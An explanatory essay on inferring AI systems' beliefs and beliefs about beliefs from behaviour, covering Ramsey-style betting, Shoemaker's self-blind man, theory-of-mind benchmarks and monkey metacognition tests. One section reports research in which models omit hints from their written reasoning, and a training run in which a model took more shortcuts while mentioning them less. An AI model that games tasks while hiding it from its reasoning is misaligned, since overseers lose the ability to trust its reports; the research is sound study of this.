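# Inferring beliefs, and beliefs about beliefs, in AI systems from behaviour rather than self-report

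## What it means to infer a belief from behaviour

A researcher can learn what an AI system believes by asking it or by watching what it does, but its answers and its behaviour do not always agree. Suppose she asks a language model (a program trained to predict text, then trained further to give helpful answers) whether the incumbent will win an election, and it says there is a 60% chance. She then offers it a bet in which it gains ten points if the incumbent wins and loses ten otherwise. At 60%, the bet is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average, but the model declines it.

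The model may not be 60% sure. Or it may be 60% sure, but its choices may not depend on points, or may give more weight to losing them than to gaining them. Or "60%" may be a figure people often use when writing about elections, unconnected to how the model handles bets. Inferring beliefs from behaviour means telling these possibilities apart. Philosophers and economists developed the methods for people, psychologists adapted them for animals, and researchers have more recently begun to try them on AI systems.

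A *first-order belief* is a belief about the world, such as that a patient is ill or that the incumbent will win. A *degree of belief* is the strength of a belief on a scale from 0 to 1. A *higher-order belief* is a belief about a belief. Psychologists often use the phrase for beliefs about what someone else believes, as when a child works out that Sally still thinks her marble is in the basket. Below, unless otherwise noted, it means a system's belief about one of its own beliefs, for instance that it is only 60% sure or that it is probably wrong.

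An *avowal* is a statement of what the system believes or how sure it is, when the listener takes the system at its word. A *behavioural signature* of some state is a pattern of behaviour to expect if the state is present and not otherwise. The "not otherwise" is where the difficulty lies, and more so for higher-order beliefs. A model that skips hard questions may do so because it believes that it does not know the answers. But it may simply have learned that questions about obscure people tend to go badly, which is a belief about questions. That would be a *first-order account* of the skipping: it uses only beliefs or evidence about the world and the task. A *second-order account* needs a state that represents the system's own beliefs, evidence or decisions. (The extreme case is the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker's self-blind man, who is supposed to behave the same with both kinds of belief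 or with only one.)

A language model's refusal of a bet is text, just as its answer "60%" is, but a researcher can treat text as a self-report or as behaviour. If she treats "60%" as a self-report, she just reads off its content. If she treats "I decline" as behaviour, she asks what would have led the model to decline rather than accept, given what was on offer. She need not assume that the model is sincere, only that it gave up the bet by declining. She can also treat "60%" as behaviour. If the figure rises when the prompt contains a favourable poll, falls when the poll is unfavourable, and doesn't change when only the poll's typeface does, then it carries information about how the model handles evidence, whether or not 0.6 is the model's degree of belief. Goldstein and Levinstein add in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that text is a good medium for action. A human being who could act only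 by typing would still have beliefs and desires, and other people could work out many of them.

### What a belief is, and what would be evidence of one

How much we can learn about a belief from behaviour depends on what a belief is. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues for a *dispositional* account, in which having a belief means having a certain pattern of dispositions. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous is disposed to say so if asked, to refuse to wear them, to think less of the taste of a friend who does, and so on indefinitely. On this account, the underlying mechanisms matter only insofar as they sustain the pattern. He compares beliefs to personality traits, because an extravert is someone who tends to act and react like one, whatever the state of their neurons.

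Schwitzgebel's surface includes conscious experience, such as the revulsion at the dungarees, and nobody can currently establish whether an AI system has any. He therefore introduces belief*, a second notion that leaves out conscious experience. A language model has the belief* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so when asked, often mentions it where relevant, seldom contradicts it or claims ignorance, draws the obvious consequences, and continues to do all this until it meets contrary evidence. By that test, the chatbots of early 2025 did well on Paris and badly on much else. Schwitzgebel asked one of them, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then in the same reply counted to the correct answer, cobalt. A newer model may well pass where that one failed, but it too would have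 to do so across many situations and many kinds of response. A dispositionalist treats a single answer as very weak evidence of belief, and a model's statement that it believes something as only one of many relevant responses.

*Interpretationism*, a closely related view associated with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, holds that a system has beliefs and desires if supposing that it has them is a good explanation of its behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply this view to language models while asking whether the models merely transmit human text, as a photocopier does. Goldstein and Levinstein give a more detailed account, in which a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote them. Interpretationists therefore look for organised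 action as evidence. The software agents of the last two years provide more of this evidence, since they break a programming job into parts, run tests and revise the plan when a test fails.

Goldstein and Levinstein worry that a model may behave quite differently when a question is reworded slightly, which makes it hard to see its outputs as means to any one goal. They sketch two replies. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs. Or perhaps the model has one steady goal, such as pleasing the user, and what it says varies while its beliefs stay the same. The second reply would let us attribute stable beliefs to the model, but would make its statements a less reliable guide to them.

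Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that a system believes something only if it has an internal state that represents it and plays the right part in producing the system's behaviour. On this view, behaviour alone is not enough to establish a belief, so researchers also need to examine a model's *activations*, the numbers that the network computes while it processes an input. They usually do this with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read some property off those numbers. In an experiment that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Their probes then used the network's activations to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

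Behavioural evidence is still needed when probes are available. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that a probe would have trouble distinguishing belief from *acceptance*, which is treating something as true for the purpose of acting. A climber who thinks a rope is probably sound may still plan as if it were not. Her belief depends on her evidence about the rope, while her acceptance depends on how far she would fall. To find out which of the two a system has, researchers must change the evidence and the stakes separately and observe what it does.

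Sceptics think that inferring beliefs from a language model's behaviour starts from a mistake. Murray Shanahan has argued that a bare language model does not really know anything, because all it does is predict sequences of words, and Emily Bender and colleagues have argued along similar lines. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) reply in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Natural selection favoured reproduction, and in the process humans came to track the truth about at least some things. Tracking the truth could likewise help a model predict text.

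*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) identifies two arguments behind most of the scepticism about beliefs in AI systems. The first is that impressive performance breaks down under small changes to the task. The second is that a model's training or mechanism already explains its outputs, leaving nothing for beliefs to explain. The paper replies to the first that failures can have mundane causes. Models miscounted the r's in "strawberry", for example, because they receive the word in chunks rather than as individual letters. It replies to the second that an explanation in terms of matrix multiplication need not compete with one in terms of beliefs, just as explanations in terms of neurons don't compete with beliefs in people. These replies seem right, but they only keep the question open. The fragility argument is more useful to experimenters because it predicts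 that the apparent belief will vanish when conditions vary, while scepticism based solely on how the model came about makes no such prediction.

### Four standards

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for judging how well a candidate qualifies as a belief, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree. They had internal representations in mind, and their examples come from probes.

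*Accuracy* requires that the candidate be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. We credit a model with beliefs partly to explain why it succeeds, and false beliefs would not explain that. But accuracy alone can mislead. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes that sorted true statements from false ones with high accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that the test sentences contained no negations, and when they added some ("Paris is not the capital of France"), accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had found something that tracked truth only in affirmative sentences.

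*Coherence* requires that the beliefs fit together. If a model assigns probability 0.6 to the incumbent winning, it should assign 0.4 to her losing, and rewording either sentence should not change these numbers. The method of measurement should also work for compound sentences such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". Testers can check coherence without knowing the right answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the model's degrees of belief in "even" and "odd" should still sum to 1. The weakness of this standard is that it can fail to distinguish truth from other properties that behave much like it, such as being believed by most Westerners.

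The remaining two are *uniformity* and *use*. Uniformity means that one method of reading the beliefs works across subjects, for the locations of cities as well as the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this is partly for the researcher's convenience, and the evidence they had was mildly against it: Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had found that the pattern marking truth differed even between positively and negatively phrased statements about cities. Use means that the model relies on the candidate when it produces its output. Here the test is to interfere. Suppose a researcher alters the activations that seem to mark "umbrellas keep people dry" as true, so that they mark it as false, and then asks the model what to take out in the rain. If it now recommends a newspaper, it was relying on that representation. (The example is their illustration and not an experiment, though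 Marks and Tegmark did run a test along these lines.)

Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that behaviour alone would reveal stable beliefs in language models, but their standards also apply to a degree of belief inferred from choices. It should be high for things that are true, obey the rules of probability (which the studies of medical diagnoses test formally) and work much the same way across topics. To meet the remaining standard, use, it must also predict a different kind of choice from those it was inferred from. Otherwise it only summarises those choices.

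A first-order belief could meet all four standards. The same standards apply to a higher-order belief, but its subject is another belief, so accuracy in particular means something different. A model's belief that it is 60% sure the incumbent will win is accurate if the model is 60% sure, even if the incumbent loses.

### One choice, many beliefs

Herrmann and Levinstein also note a limit on what use can show. True beliefs help both a model that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to deceive, but the two will output very different sentences. Because behaviour depends on both belief and desire, a single choice is consistent with many combinations of the two. Robert Stalnaker, whom Goldstein and Levinstein quote, defined each in terms of the other. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be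 disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true.

In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed getting round this by varying the bets. Three systems might all refuse the bet on the incumbent for different reasons. System A has a degree of belief of 0.4 and weights points gained and lost equally. System B has a degree of belief of 0.6 but weights a lost point twice as heavily as a gained one, so the bet is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 to it. System C also has a degree of belief of 0.6 but gives points no weight.

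The experimenter now offers the reverse bet, ten points on the incumbent losing. A accepts, with an average gain of 2 points, but B turns this one down too (0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −8). To measure their beliefs, the experimenter starts with an event that the system treats as even, such as a coin toss. Ramsey's test for this was whether the subject is indifferent to swapping the prizes between the two outcomes. She keeps ten points at risk and raises the prize until the system is just willing to bet. A is willing at 10 points and B only at 20, which shows how heavily each weighs a loss. She then repeats the procedure with a bet on the incumbent winning, which A accepts only at 15 points and B at 13⅓.

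Let *c* be the coin prize and *e* the election prize. The coin's two outcomes are equally likely, so *c* equals the weight the system gives to losing the ten points. At the turning point on the election, *p* × *e* = (1 − *p*) × *c*, where *p* is the system's degree of belief, so *p* = *c* / (*c* + *e*). This gives 10/25 = 0.4 for A and 20/33⅓ = 0.6 for B, assuming that every extra point of prize is worth the same to the system. The calculation rightly gives no value for C, because C's choices do not respond to the prize.

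Varying the stakes also helps apply Friedman and Duede's distinction. If *p* is the same for bets of ten points and ten thousand, with the evidence unchanged, that looks like belief. If *p* changes with the stakes, the system may only be accepting the claim where little depends on it, or each extra point may be worth less to it the more points it has.

Herrmann and Levinstein thought that the usual incentives for revealing beliefs would fail with a language model. One can ask a person to choose between a dollar if P happens and a dollar if Q happens, and her choice shows which she thinks is more likely. One can also ask a forecaster to announce a probability *x*, then pay her 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − *x*² dollars if it does not. She expects the highest payment when *x* is her real degree of belief, which gives her a reason to report it honestly. But a model cannot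 collect the money and might not be motivated by it.

Experimenters can write a goal into the prompt, such as getting as many points as possible. Goldstein and Levinstein treat such borrowed goals as evidence against the idea that models have desires of their own. But they are convenient for measuring belief, because the experimenter knows what the goal is supposed to be. The experimenter still has to assume that the model has adopted the goal, but can test that assumption with a check like Ramsey's. If the model bets the same way whatever the prize, it is like C, and its bets are no evidence of what it believes.

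### Why a model's own word is weak evidence

When a person says "I'm fairly sure", that is usually decent evidence of their confidence. It is weaker evidence from a language model, because the model learned to write from text in which people constantly describe their own minds. It would therefore produce fluent reports of confidence and doubt whether or not it had either. Grzankowski and colleagues resist most sceptical arguments of this kind, but they think this one plausibly works against reports of conscious experience, because training explains the reports without any need to appeal to experience. They do not extend the argument to beliefs in general, but it does seem to apply to *statements* about beliefs. Human writing is a ready source for the sentence "I am 60% sure", but a much less obvious source for the pattern of bets that a 60% believer would take as the prizes change.

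Models also leave things out when they describe their own workings. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) gave two models hints about the answers to test questions and, where the hint changed the answer, checked whether the reasoning the model wrote before answering mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to the Brazilian news report *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (Exame, 2026). Exame also describes work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them, so a model that leaves out a hint is not always hiding it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed for not mentioning the hint counted as faithful on other measures.

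Training can also move what a model says and what it does in opposite directions. In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, meaning ways of scoring well on a task without doing what its designers wanted, had accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any released model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

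Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was going away. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty was responsible. The reasoning was still of some use, since even at the end the model mentioned nearly two thirds of the shortcuts it took. Google now avoids training directly against the systems that monitor its models' reasoning, in order to keep that reasoning informative, according to a statement that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. In this run the model left out what it was doing, not how sure it was, but a penalty on expressions of doubt could presumably distort what a model says about its confidence in the same way.

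Training can also make models more likely to admit what influenced their answers. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues first trained models to acknowledge when a cue in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A, had influenced them. They then trained the models on tasks that rewarded following such cues to wrong answers. The models acknowledged a cue's influence 8% of the time before both stages of training and 94% of the time afterwards. Models given only the second stage acknowledged it 10% of the time, and 88% of their responses exploited a cue without mentioning it.

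## Shoemaker's self-blind man: acting the same without beliefs about one's beliefs

The American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker argued that a rational man who had ordinary beliefs but never noticed having them would not reveal this through his behaviour. The argument matters for AI systems because, if their statements about their own beliefs are weak evidence, the rest of their behaviour may seem to be better evidence. Shoemaker introduced such a man, George, in *On Knowing One's Own Mind* (1988), and developed the argument in his 1994 lectures, *Self-Knowledge and "Inner Sense"*.

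Shoemaker argues against the idea that people know their own minds through a kind of inner perception. He opens the second lecture, reprinted in 1996 as *Self-knowledge and “inner sense.” Lecture II*, with two views that he rejects. The first is the Cartesian view that the mind is transparent to itself, so people are aware of every mental state they have. The second, which underlies what he calls the broad perceptual model, is that mental states exist independently of our knowing about them, just as physical objects exist independently of our seeing them.

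If the perceptual model is right, an otherwise normal person could lack the inner sense, as a blind person lacks sight, a condition Shoemaker calls *self-blindness*. The University of Notre Dame's *A guide to Shoemaker's 'Self-knowledge and inner sense'* (2004) defines someone as self-blind about a type of mental state if he has the concepts needed to think about it but no introspective access to it. An animal with no concept of belief is therefore not self-blind about its beliefs. George, Shoemaker's self-blind man, understands what believing is and is as intelligent and rational as anyone else. He can find out what he believes only as an outsider would, by watching what he does or studying his brain.

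Shoemaker thought that nobody could be in George's position. The main step in his argument, that George would act just like everyone else, matters for inferring beliefs from behaviour.

### How George would behave

The obvious way for George to reveal his self-blindness would be to say something like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining." He might see rain through the window, infer from leaving without an umbrella that he doesn't believe it is raining, and report both findings. G. E. Moore noticed something absurd about asserting such a sentence, although it is not a contradiction and may well be true, since it often rains without a given person believing it. This is known as *Moore's paradox*.

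*Shoemaker on self-blindness* (Byrne and Paul, 2015) gives Shoemaker's reasons for thinking that George would not do this. George has the concept of belief, so he can see what is wrong with Moore's sentence, and because he is rational he avoids it. He can also see that he should give the same answer to "Is it raining?" and "Do you believe that it is raining?", since answering yes to one and no to the other would amount to asserting Moore's sentence in two parts. So he says "I believe that it is raining" whenever he would say "It is raining". He also uses "I believe" to soften a claim. *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge* (Parrott, 2017) gives the example of someone who has lost his keys and says, on a hunch, "I believe the keys are in my office." Shoemaker concludes that nothing in George's behaviour, verbal or otherwise, would reveal that he lacks the usual knowledge of his beliefs.

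If a self-blind man would be undetectable, we might all be self-blind. Shoemaker found this absurd and took it as a reason to reject his starting assumption that George is self-blind. But according to *We Are Not All ‘Self‐Blind’*, Alison Gopnik and Peter Carruthers hold that self-blindness is roughly the normal human condition, because people infer their own attitudes in the same sort of way that they infer other people's.

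### Looking at the world to answer a question about oneself

George answers questions about his beliefs in an ordinary way. Neta, in *The Puzzle of Transparency*, quotes an example from Gareth Evans. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you think about armies and alliances, not about yourself, just as you would if they had asked whether there will be one. Philosophers call this *transparency* because you look through the question about your mind to a question about the world.

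Byrne's *Introspection and Evidence* describes his theory that people learn what they believe by inferring "I believe that *p*" from *p*. A person who reasons from the premise that it is raining in Lisbon already believes that it is, so the conclusion is true even if the premise is false. It still looks like a bad inference, because rain in Lisbon is hardly evidence that anyone in particular believes it is raining there. The method works only for one's own beliefs, since nobody can find out what a friend believes about the weather just by checking the weather.

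The same goes for degrees of belief. A language model can answer "How sure are you that the incumbent will win?" by estimating how likely she is to win. It might then infer that it is 60% sure, as Byrne's theory would have it, and so form a belief about its own belief. Or "I am 60% sure" might just be how it states its estimate of her chances, without any belief about its own belief. The output is the same in both cases. As long as the model says "I believe that *p*" whenever it would say "*p*", and only then, its first-order beliefs are enough to explain both statements.

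### What George's success would show

If Shoemaker is right about how George would behave, one possible conclusion is that a higher-order belief is just a first-order belief in someone who is rational and has the concept of belief. This is close to Shoemaker's own view. In a 2009 paper that Parrott quotes, he holds that the belief that one believes *p* has the belief that *p* as an essential part, so nobody can believe that they believe *p* without believing *p*. On this view, if George behaves as Shoemaker describes, he has the higher-order belief, and an experimenter who keeps looking for it has misunderstood what it is.

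The other possible conclusion is that a higher-order belief is a further state that George lacks and that this sort of behaviour cannot reveal. Kind's *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox* (2003) defends the perceptual view along these lines. She argues that Shoemaker confuses self-knowledge with introspective awareness, which is only one way of getting it. George has third-person evidence about his beliefs that Shoemaker overlooks, and Kind thinks this evidence can explain why he avoids Moore's sentence. According to Barnett's *Self-Knowledge Requirements and Moore's Paradox*, she also points out that anyone who isn't a behaviourist already accepts that two people can act alike and differ mentally.

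Byrne and Paul ask why Shomaker hasn't simply described a way to fake self-knowledge. Even if George's reasoning gave him real self-knowledge, they say, the rest of us might still have an inner sense, with reasoning like his as a backup. They compare people with red-green colour blindness, who use other cues to apply the words "red" and "green" so well that they usually don't know they are colour-blind until they take a special test. Nobody discovered the condition until 1798. Colour-blind people's success with these words doesn't show that everyone else lacks normal colour vision.

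Shoemaker answered the charge of behaviourism by arguing that people do have a faculty for knowing their own beliefs, and that it would be bizarre for evolution to have supplied it if they would have behaved exactly the same without it. Barnett does not think this is decisive, but he shares the suspicion of a mental faculty that has no effects on behaviour. The argument is much less help with a language model because it assumes that the faculty exists. That is reasonable enough for people, but whether a model has such a faculty is what we are trying to find out.

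Parrott takes a position between the two. He is willing to grant that no rational person could be self-blind, but he denies that this makes the higher-order belief part of the first-order one. Suppose a woman notices that she keeps checking her locks and walks home quickly, glancing over her shoulder. She has good evidence that she believes her neighbourhood is unsafe, but not that it is unsafe. If she could learn of her beliefs only in this way, she would have to treat them as things she might hold for no good reason. Parrott thinks a rational person cannot regard her own beliefs like that, so she must have more direct access to them. On his view, this access comes from her being rational, and the belief and the belief about it remain separate states.

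The Notre Dame guide supports this with a comparison. It is necessarily true that every human being who is short-lived by our standards dies before 120, but this follows from the meaning of "short-lived", not from what it is to be human. Similarly, Shoemaker considers only people who are rational and have the concept of belief, so he may have shown something about them without showing anything about what it is to believe.

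Parrott's position leaves the most room for experiments, because the agents that researchers test are not ideally rational. Discussion questions for an MIT course (2015) raise the possibility that self-knowledge fails only where rationality fails. If a belief and the belief about it are separate states, they might fail to match in a system that reasons imperfectly, and the system would then act on a mistaken view of what it believes. On Shoemaker's account, a failure of rationality could leave a system without the higher-order belief but could not make it falsely believe that it believes something, so a convincing case of such a false belief would count against him.

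### Where George would give himself away

Barnett argues that even a perfectly rational George would behave differently from us in cases where his behaviour is misleading about what he believes. In an example from Byrne and Paul, the forecast is for rain and the cat has come in soaking wet, but the self-blind person is going out without an umbrella, carrying important papers that rain would ruin. The person's behaviour suggests that they don't expect rain, even though the evidence about the weather points to it.

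Shoemaker considered such a case and replied that it could not really arise. George's evidence about what he believes should include the fact that he has strong evidence of rain, and people who have strong evidence of rain generally believe that it's raining. Byrne and Paul object that to *have* this evidence is, at the very least, to believe that the cat came in wet and so on. George could take the fact into account only if he already knew some of his own beliefs, and he is supposed to be blind to them. This seems to me the weakest point in Shoemaker's argument.<br>

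Barnett describes three situations in which George would make a mistake. In one, he is taking a true-or-false exam in permanent marker, and the statement "I, George, do not believe that it will rain" comes before "It will rain". He left his umbrella at home, so he marks the first statement as true, and later he marks the second as true as well. He wanted his answers to be consistent, but he was wrong about what he believed.

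In another situation, a vendor has only one kind of umbrella left, which opens only if the person renting it did not believe, when renting it, that it would rain. Someone who knows that she expects rain sees that the umbrella is useless to her, but George may well rent it. In the third situation, the exam contains Moore's sentence itself, but a wrong answer loses no more points than a right one gains, and George may mark the sentence as true.

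George would still never assert "It will rain, but I don't believe it will" in conversation. Barnett's explanation is that asserting something false has bad consequences, so asserting something is strong evidence that one believes it. George can reason that if he asserts the sentence, he probably believes it will rain, which would make the second half false. Renting an umbrella, or marking an answer on an exam with mild penalties, is much weaker evidence of what he believes. Avoiding Moore's sentence in conversation is therefore a poor guide to how George will act elsewhere.

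Declan Smithies uses the paradox to argue for a stronger conclusion, that rational thinkers know all their beliefs. According to *Self-Knowledge and Ideal Rationality* (Gertler, 2021), he thinks this best explains why it is always irrational even to *believe* something of Moore's form. Barnett disputes that such beliefs are always irrational. He thinks that if George's evidence supports both halves, it may be rational for George to believe the whole, though still irrational to assert it.

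George could get all three situations right by using transparency, which here means ignoring the missing umbrella and asking himself whether it will rain. He thinks it will, so he leaves the statement about himself unmarked, walks past the vendor and doesn't endorse Moore's sentence. Barnett's George fails because he consults his behaviour, forms a *false* higher-order belief and acts on it. An agent whose higher-order belief is *missing* could pass by using transparency, at least when the question is about what it believes now. Transparency is less reliable for what the agent believed earlier, on different evidence. An agent whose higher-order belief is *out of date* will go wrong about the present, because it acts on a degree of belief it no longer has.

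### A bet on the world and a bet on an answer

An example with invented numbers shows how a false belief about one's own beliefs could affect bets. An experimenter asks a system whether the incumbent will win. The system answers "yes" if its degree of belief is above 0.5, answers "no" if it is below, and picks at random if it is exactly 0.5. The experimenter offers it two bets in a later session, where it has the same evidence but no memory of its answer. The system gains ten points for a winning bet and loses fifteen for a losing one. One bet is that the incumbent will win, and the other is that the system answered "yes" in the earlier session.

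The system's degree of belief that the incumbent will win is 0.9, but it thinks this degree of belief is 0.5. It knows its own rule for answering, and it accepts any bet with a positive expected value. It accepts the bet on the incumbent, which has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 15 = 7.5 points. It declines the bet that it earlier answered "yes", because it thinks its answer was a coin toss, which makes the expected value 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 15 = −2.5 points. A system that knew its degree of belief was 0.9 would be certain that it had said "yes" and would accept both bets.

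Ramsey's method of varying the prize gives the same two probabilities. With 15 points at risk, the system starts betting on the incumbent when the prize reaches 1⅔ points, and on its earlier answer when the prize reaches 15 points. These thresholds correspond to probabilities of 15/16⅔ = 0.9 and 15/30 = 0.5.

The system's belief about the election cannot explain both choices by itself, but the rest of the explanation need not be a belief about that belief. The system's answers are events in the world, and it may have learned from its training text that models like it give erratic answers about elections. It would then decline the bet on its answer without representing how sure it is of anything. Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, draws on Shoemaker's lectures to make a similar criticism of language models' reports on themselves. She thinks these reports rest on information that would serve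 equally well for judging another system.

Agreement between the bets is even easier to explain without higher-order beliefs. Suppose the system has no view about how sure it is. When the experimenter offers the bet on its earlier answer, it works out again whether the incumbent will win, gets "yes", and bets that the earlier session gave the same answer. It accepts both bets, as a system with an accurate higher-order belief would, but it needs only a belief about the election and the assumption that the same question tends to get the same answer. Games that reward models for identifying their own answers have this problem, because a model can succeed by answering the question again. Tests that let monkeys decline a question have a similar problem, because the animals may have learned only which questions go badly.

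The experimenter can make re-answering harder by changing the evidence. Suppose the system's credence was 0.3 when it first answered, so it said "no", and a favourable poll has since raised it to 0.9. If it re-answers the question now, it gets "yes" and loses the bet. A system that had kept a record of its 0.3 credence would win, although that record would mislead it about its present belief if it were never updated. But a system that could disregard the poll and then re-answer would win too, so changing the evidence catches only systems that re-answer without disregarding the new evidence.

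### Beliefs about other people's beliefs

Shortcuts like these also affect tests of whether models can track what people believe about each other's beliefs. The question "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" involves four levels of belief. But if all four people watched the cake's last move together, a model can answer correctly by tracking only where the cake went.

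You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, measure how many of a question's levels the story actually separates. They represent the story as a series of events, recording who observed each one and who knew about whose observation. They then divide the question into ever longer parts: what Amy thinks, what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on. For each part they find the latest event that settles it. The *effective order* of the question is the number of different events they end up with:

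*r* = |{*s*₁, …, *s*ₖ}|

Here *k* is the number of levels in the question and *s*ⱼ is the latest event that settles the first *j* of them. A question has full effective order if *r* = *k*.

Take the two-level question "Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is?" If Amy and Ben both watch the cake go into the cupboard and nothing else happens, that one event determines both what Amy thinks and what she thinks Ben thinks, so the effective order is 1. If Ben then leaves and Amy moves the cake to the fridge, the move determines what Amy thinks, but what she thinks Ben thinks still depends on the event they both watched. The effective order is then 2, and the cake's actual location is no longer the right answer.

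You and colleagues applied the measure to the most deeply nested questions in three published tests, ToMi, ExploreToM and Hi-ToM. Most of the questions had a lower effective order than their wording suggested.

| Test | Questions | Levels in the wording | Mean effective order | Share with full effective order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 1,998 | 2 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM | 3,298 | 2 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
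| Hi-ToM | 120 | 4 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

In Hi-ToM, 89 of the 120 four-level questions had an effective order of 1 or 2. For 85% of them, the right answer matched either the answer to a shorter version of the question or the object's actual final location. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model can follow four levels of belief.

The researchers wrote 1,000 questions of full effective order, with one to five levels each. When four leading models answered directly, their average accuracy fell from 73.5% at one level to 20.0% at four. The best, GPT-6 Sol, fell from 92.0% to 32.5%. When the models could reason first, they averaged 60.5% at four levels and 57.9% at five, so the direct answers understate what they can do. People also struggled in a small pilot where they could not reread the stories, getting 6.7% of the four-level questions right, against 41.7% of comparison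 questions that allowed shortcuts.

When models answer wrongly, they often seem to have stopped partway down the chain. At four levels, 75% of Gemma 4 31B's errors and 50% of Qwen3-32B's, both smaller models, were correct answers to a shorter version of the question.

Full effective order does not rule out every shortcut. Two different events can leave the cake in the same place, and You and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not establish the least computation a respondent needs. They also wrote a simple program that searches backwards through a list of events for the latest one that settles each part of a question. The program answered all 90 questions they tried it on when it had correct records of who had observed what and who knew about it.

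## Monkeys that decline a memory test: two explanations of one choice

Researchers who study animals also have to decide how many levels of belief an explanation needs. When a vervet monkey sees a leopard, it gives a particular alarm call, and the monkeys around it run into the trees. Daniel Dennett's *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology* (1983) uses these calls to distinguish *orders* of explanation. The call might be just a symptom of fear, like a scream. On a first-order explanation, the caller has beliefs and desires about the world. It believes that a leopard is near and wants the others to run. On a second-order explanation, the caller wants the others to *believe* that a leopard is near, which is a desire about a belief.

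All of these fit the ordinary case, so Dennett asked which experiments would tell the orders apart. Suppose the other monkeys are already up a tree but haven't noticed the leopard. A caller that only wants them up the tree has no reason to call, but one that wants them to believe there is a leopard does. If a monkey on the ground is staring at the leopard without moving, only the caller that wants it up the tree has a reason to call.

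Dennett's example concerns a monkey's beliefs about what other monkeys believe. To find out whether animals have beliefs about their own beliefs, researchers have mostly used *opt-out tests*, in which the subject may decline a question, usually for a smaller or safer reward. An animal that declines may believe that it doesn't know the answer, or it may have stronger and weaker beliefs about pictures and food but none about its own beliefs. The same two kinds of explanation are possible when a language model skips hard questions.

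### Hampton's experiment

Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, tested two male rhesus monkeys. Each monkey saw an image, the *sample*, and after a delay had to pick it out from four images. The right choice earned a favourite food and a wrong one earned nothing, as Griffin explains in *Animals know more than we used to think*, a commentary in the same journal issue. A monkey that guessed would be right a quarter of the time. During training, Hampton lengthened the delay until the monkeys performed better than chance but less than perfectly. A monkey that always remembered the sample, or never did, would have had no reason to treat some tests differently from others.

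The monkey made its decision at the end of the delay, before the four images appeared. On two thirds of trials, it could either take the test or decline it and receive a less attractive food for certain. On the remaining third, it had to take the test. If the monkeys had declined at random, they would have done equally well on the chosen and forced tests. They did better on the tests they chose, so they mostly declined tests they would have been more likely to fail.

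Hampton then changed how much the monkeys had to remember but kept the foods and the choice the same. On some trials he showed no sample, and the monkeys overwhelmingly declined the test. He also varied the delay, and they declined more often after longer delays.

Later studies support the main result. Templer and Hampton (2011), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, found that six monkeys were more accurate when they could decline the test, and that this carried over to several new versions of the task. The review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* lists further studies in which monkeys declined more often after a long delay or when no sample was shown. (*Metacognition* is the monitoring and control of one's own thinking.) *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys* (2025) compared judgements that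 six monkeys made during the delay with judgements they made once the test was in view. Both kinds were accurate, but the most accurate were those made with the test in view, in a task the monkeys could solve by recognising an image as familiar. Seeing an image triggers the sense that it is familiar, so we would expect this result if the judgement and the answer draw on the same memory signal.

### Cues that an onlooker could use

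Hampton's experiment was partly a response to earlier work by J. D. Smith and colleagues, which Hampton reviews in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*. In 1995 Smith's group trained a dolphin to press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone, down to 1,200 hertz. A third paddle replaced the current trial with an easy one. The dolphin rarely pressed the third paddle for low tones but pressed it more often as the tones approached 2,100 hertz, where the dolphin made the most mistakes. Monkeys that judged the density of dots on a screen behaved similarly.

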